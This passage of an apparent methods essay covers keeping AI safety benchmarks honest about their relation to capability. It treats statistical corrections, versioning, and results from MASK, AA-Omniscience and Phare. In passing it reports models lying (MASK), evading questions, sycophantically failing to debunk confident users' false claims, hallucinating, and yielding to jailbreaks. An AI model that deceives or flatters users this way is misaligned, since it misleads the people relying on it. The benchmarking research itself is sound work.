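When the number of checks is known, the simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by that number. Four checks at 1.25% each keep the chance of any false warning just under 5%. The correction also makes each check less sensitive. With 50 independent models, the correlation that triggers a warning rises from about 0.28 to 0.35, and the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 in any one cohort falls from 56% to 35%.

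A maintainer who also tests many sub-scores or developers may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and reports the first $k$ as findings. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 17 models for sycophancy and found that 10 became significantly worse at debunking false claims when the user sounded confident. The procedure would also suit a flatness record with a separate correlation for each type of item.

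Many leaderboards have no fixed number of checks, because their maintainers add models as they come out and look at the chart each time. As the number of looks grows, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches certainty. It grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each look reuses the earlier data. Four equally spaced looks at the 5% level give about a 13% chance of a false alarm, compared with 19% for four independent tests.

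A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each look, built so that all of them contain the true value with a stated probability, however often anyone looks. Let $V$ be the sum of $n-3$ over the cohorts so far, $\alpha$ the allowed error, and $\tau$ a positive constant chosen in advance. One standard version puts this margin on either side of the cumulative average on Fisher's scale:

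$$\frac{1}{V}\sqrt{(V+\tau)\,\ln\frac{V+\tau}{\tau\alpha^2}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=20$, the intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as ordinary 90% intervals. After the fourth invented cohort, the upper end of the cumulative interval would be just above 0.40 instead of 0.33, so the average would no longer pass. After the first cohort, only a correlation within about 0.004 of zero could have passed. The much wider intervals let a maintainer check the results at any time, but one who can keep to a schedule does better with fixed cohorts. Both methods also assume that errors are independent across cohorts, which is only roughly true when the same developers appear in all of them.

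### Why new items restart the test

Replacing items creates a different benchmark, and results for the old items may not apply to the new ones. If a maintainer runs the new items on the 60 later models and keeps the flattest items, those models join the construction roster, so the new list can only be tested on models released after it is final.

Some revisions carry over more evidence than others. Suppose the old version's scores have a correlation of exactly zero with capability, and the two versions' scores have a correlation of $r$ with each other across the same models. Then the new version's capability correlation can be at most

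$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

in either direction. With $r=0.9$, which most people would call close agreement, the limit is 0.44, already past a margin of 0.4. With $r=0.95$ it is 0.31.

The public and private questions in AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall and hallucination, agree much more closely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between the two sets across 86 models. If one set were exactly flat, the other's correlation with capability could be at most 0.13. A maintainer who plans for replacements can get similar agreement by setting aside some filtered items at random and introducing them later. The new version still needs its own cohort, because the limit applies only to the models that took both versions.

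In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and the 600 that had been public, and added new ones, so the change was more than a random swap. Artificial Analysis warns that new scores are not directly comparable with old ones, and publishes both side by side. A flatness record should likewise show the capability correlations for the old and new versions side by side.

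Scorers change too. AA-Omniscience has had three grading models since November 2025, and the first was replaced because it had been deprecated. If re-scoring an old cohort's stored answers with the new grader changes the correlation, the switch warrants a new version.

### Databases and documentation standards

Parts of a flatness record already exist. AIMS, a Stanford lab, publishes a measurement database with item-level responses for many benchmarks, including two sets from HELM Safety. The *XSTest* set has 36,450 responses, one from each of 81 models to each of 450 prompts. These prompts test whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and they include similar requests that are unsafe. The *Anthropic Red Team* set has 995 prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, also with responses from 81 models. The database marks both sets as saturated.

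AIMS also fits a Rasch model to XSTest. The Rasch model gives each AI model an ability and each item a difficulty, and predicts the probability of a pass from the difference. On held-out responses, a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure about 90% of the time. This is a good check on data quality, but it doesn't test flatness, because the fitted "ability" is performance on XSTest itself.

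Neither entry includes a capability correlation or groups the models by release date. Someone with a capability score for the 81 models could add both and calculate separate correlations for the safe and unsafe prompts. The saturation label is a reason to be cautious about any result near zero. Kaiyom and colleagues had already warned of possible saturation when they launched HELM Safety with 24 models.

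Documentation standards cover other fields in a flatness record. In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) propose a standard card for a benchmark's objectives, methods, data sources and limitations, which they tested with people who make and use benchmarks. Maintainers could record the benchmark version, the scorer and the original prediction on such a card, but the card describes the benchmark, and a flatness record also needs a dated series of results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recommends that every safety score come with a statement of what it measures, how it is calculated and which models were evaluated. That statement would cover about half of the fields above.

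Current practice falls well short of this. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% use a fixed dataset and that benchmarks typically report point estimates without confidence intervals. Although 94% acknowledge uncertainty, most do so through disclaimers, and practical work on it mainly concerns the reliability of graders.

Two of Yu and colleagues' ten recommendations concern maintaining benchmarks. One is to lock and version everything needed to repeat a measurement. The other is for benchmark makers to keep recalibrating their benchmarks, as some already do with current news or with human evaluations every two months. The two recommendations conflict unless maintainers give each revision its own version and report its results separately. None of the ten covers rechecking how the score relates to capability.

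### Benchmarks that went on testing new models

Three benchmarks launched with statements that safety or reliability doesn't simply follow capability. Their later histories differ, but none has led to a proper test of whether flatness holds on later models.

MASK, the honesty benchmark described earlier, was reported to show that larger models are more accurate but not more honest. This claim concerns safetywashing, not flatness, because the correlation between honesty and training compute was −59.9%. With 27 models, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval from about −80% to −28%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the models come from only five families. Ren and colleagues kept 500 of the 1,500 examples private to detect overfitting, which a long-running record also needs to do. No one appears to have published a recheck of the correlation on a later cohort.

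A recheck of MASK would have to separate honesty from evasion. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evading a question counts the same as answering it truthfully. No model in the launch results was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. If newer models evaded questions more often, the score could begin to rise with capability even if none of them told the truth more often.

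Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AA-Omniscience* that overall intelligence "does not reliably predict" strong knowledge or low hallucination rates. They compared 36 models' results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and pointed to exceptions in both directions, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which was more reliable than several models with higher index scores. They gave no correlation, and exceptions like these could occur even if the correlation were quite strong.

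At that time the index didn't include AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis added it in January 2026 with a 15% weight, so the chart that still plots the benchmark against the index now partly compares the benchmark with itself. If a component with that weight is unrelated to the rest of an index and varies equally widely across models, it will still correlate with the whole index at about 0.17, or 0.33 if it varies twice as widely. A flatness record would use an index that excludes the benchmark.

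The top score has risen from 4.8 at launch to 67 on the newer and mostly harder questions. The change can be broken down, because the score depends on two published numbers. Let $A$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly, and $H$ the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions to which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Then

$$\text{score}=100\,\big(A-H(1-A)\big).$$

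Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model at launch, answered 36% correctly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answered 79% correctly, which implies about 57%. Fable's higher overall score therefore came from more correct answers, not from a greater tendency to decline questions it couldn't answer. These are only two models from one developer on different question sets, but they show why the record needs a separate correlation for each part of a score. Knowledge almost certainly rises with capability, while the hallucination rate may not. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 8%.

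Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, launched Phare in 2025 to test models for hallucination, bias and harmful content. Dora (2025) reported in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that the models ranked highest on LMArena were "not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination", but again gave no coefficient.

Phare is the clearest case of a recheck. Eight months later, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) added newer models, including reasoning models, and compared scores with LMArena ratings again. This time the ratings were "a strong predictor of hallucination robustness". They had almost no link with resistance to misinformation (false premises in a user's question) and no statistical correlation with bias. The strong link for hallucination doesn't contradict the launch statement, which was a weak claim, because the top-rated models can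 fall short of first place even when the correlation is high.

Berenstein's account of the results contains two contradictions. Berenstein writes that more capable models are safer on misinformation, but elsewhere reports almost no link. Berenstein also writes that more capable models are safer against jailbreaks that hide a request in a code, but elsewhere that less capable models resist these better, probably because they cannot decode the request. A table of correlations with intervals would have resolved both contradictions.

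The choice of capability measure may also matter. Berenstein suggests that visitors to LMArena prefer models that don't contradict them, which would raise the ratings of models that go along with false premises. That preference could explain a weak link between the ratings and misinformation resistance. Comparing resistance with a second capability score, built from tests with objectively correct answers, would help show whether it does.

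Phare's results by developer would be useful in a flatness record. Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted fewer than half.

### Objections to continuous reporting

The most practical objection is cost. The cost is modest for a question-and-answer benchmark, where testing 60 models on 100 items takes 6,000 answers per cohort, or 54,000 if the maintainer also runs the 800 discarded items. Benchmarks that put agents through long tasks cost much more, and their maintainers may manage only one cohort every two years. Maintainers can't count on developers to supply the data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse.

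Companies also withdraw models, sometimes before a cohort closes. The maintainer should therefore run each model soon after its release and store the full answers. Waiting until the cohort closes would lose some models, probably not at random. The maintainer can re-score stored answers later but can't test a withdrawn model on new items, so the first run needs to include any reserve items.

A harder problem is that maintainers have an interest in the result. A maintainer whose benchmark is known for being independent of capability would rather not report that it no longer is. A company that sells safety testing can have the opposite interest, because it benefits if people believe that better models are no safer. These interests are not a reason to assume bad faith. Phare's jailbreak results were unflattering to Google, even though Google DeepMind is one of its research and funding partners.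 Still, publishing item-level responses lets outsiders repeat the calculation, and an expiry date lets readers learn something from a missing update. Without an expiry date, a maintainer can stop measuring and leave the old claim in place.

Regular reporting could also tempt maintainers to re-filter the items whenever the correlation drifts. Re-filtering can help. In the earlier worked example, filtering on 23 models left an expected true correlation of 0.49, and filtering on all 83 models now available would lower that to about 0.21 if the models were independent. But a maintainer who issues a new version before each cohort closes always has a new in-sample correlation near zero and never faces a prospective test. Maintainers can remove most of the advantage of issuing versions early by keeping the old version running until its cohort is complete and listing every version's result on one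 page.

Re-filtering can also change what the benchmark measures. If stronger models become more willing to help with cyberattacks, the items on cyberattacks will correlate negatively with capability, and the filter will remove them. The new version will look flat because it has lost the items that detected the danger. Readers could see this if maintainers published a list of removed items by subject.

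Finally, a rising correlation may be good news. Berenstein found that larger models and reasoning models were significantly better at refusing to produce harmful content. If developers have learned to make their strongest models their safest, a benchmark that reflects this is working as it should, and a public warning could make it look broken. Maintainers can partly address this by writing in the record that scores now rise with capability, without commenting on the benchmark's quality. They should still withdraw the claim that the benchmark is independent of capability, because it is no longer true.

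A maintainer in this position can also publish how far each model's score is above or below the cohort's trend line, so that readers can still compare the safety of models with similar ability.
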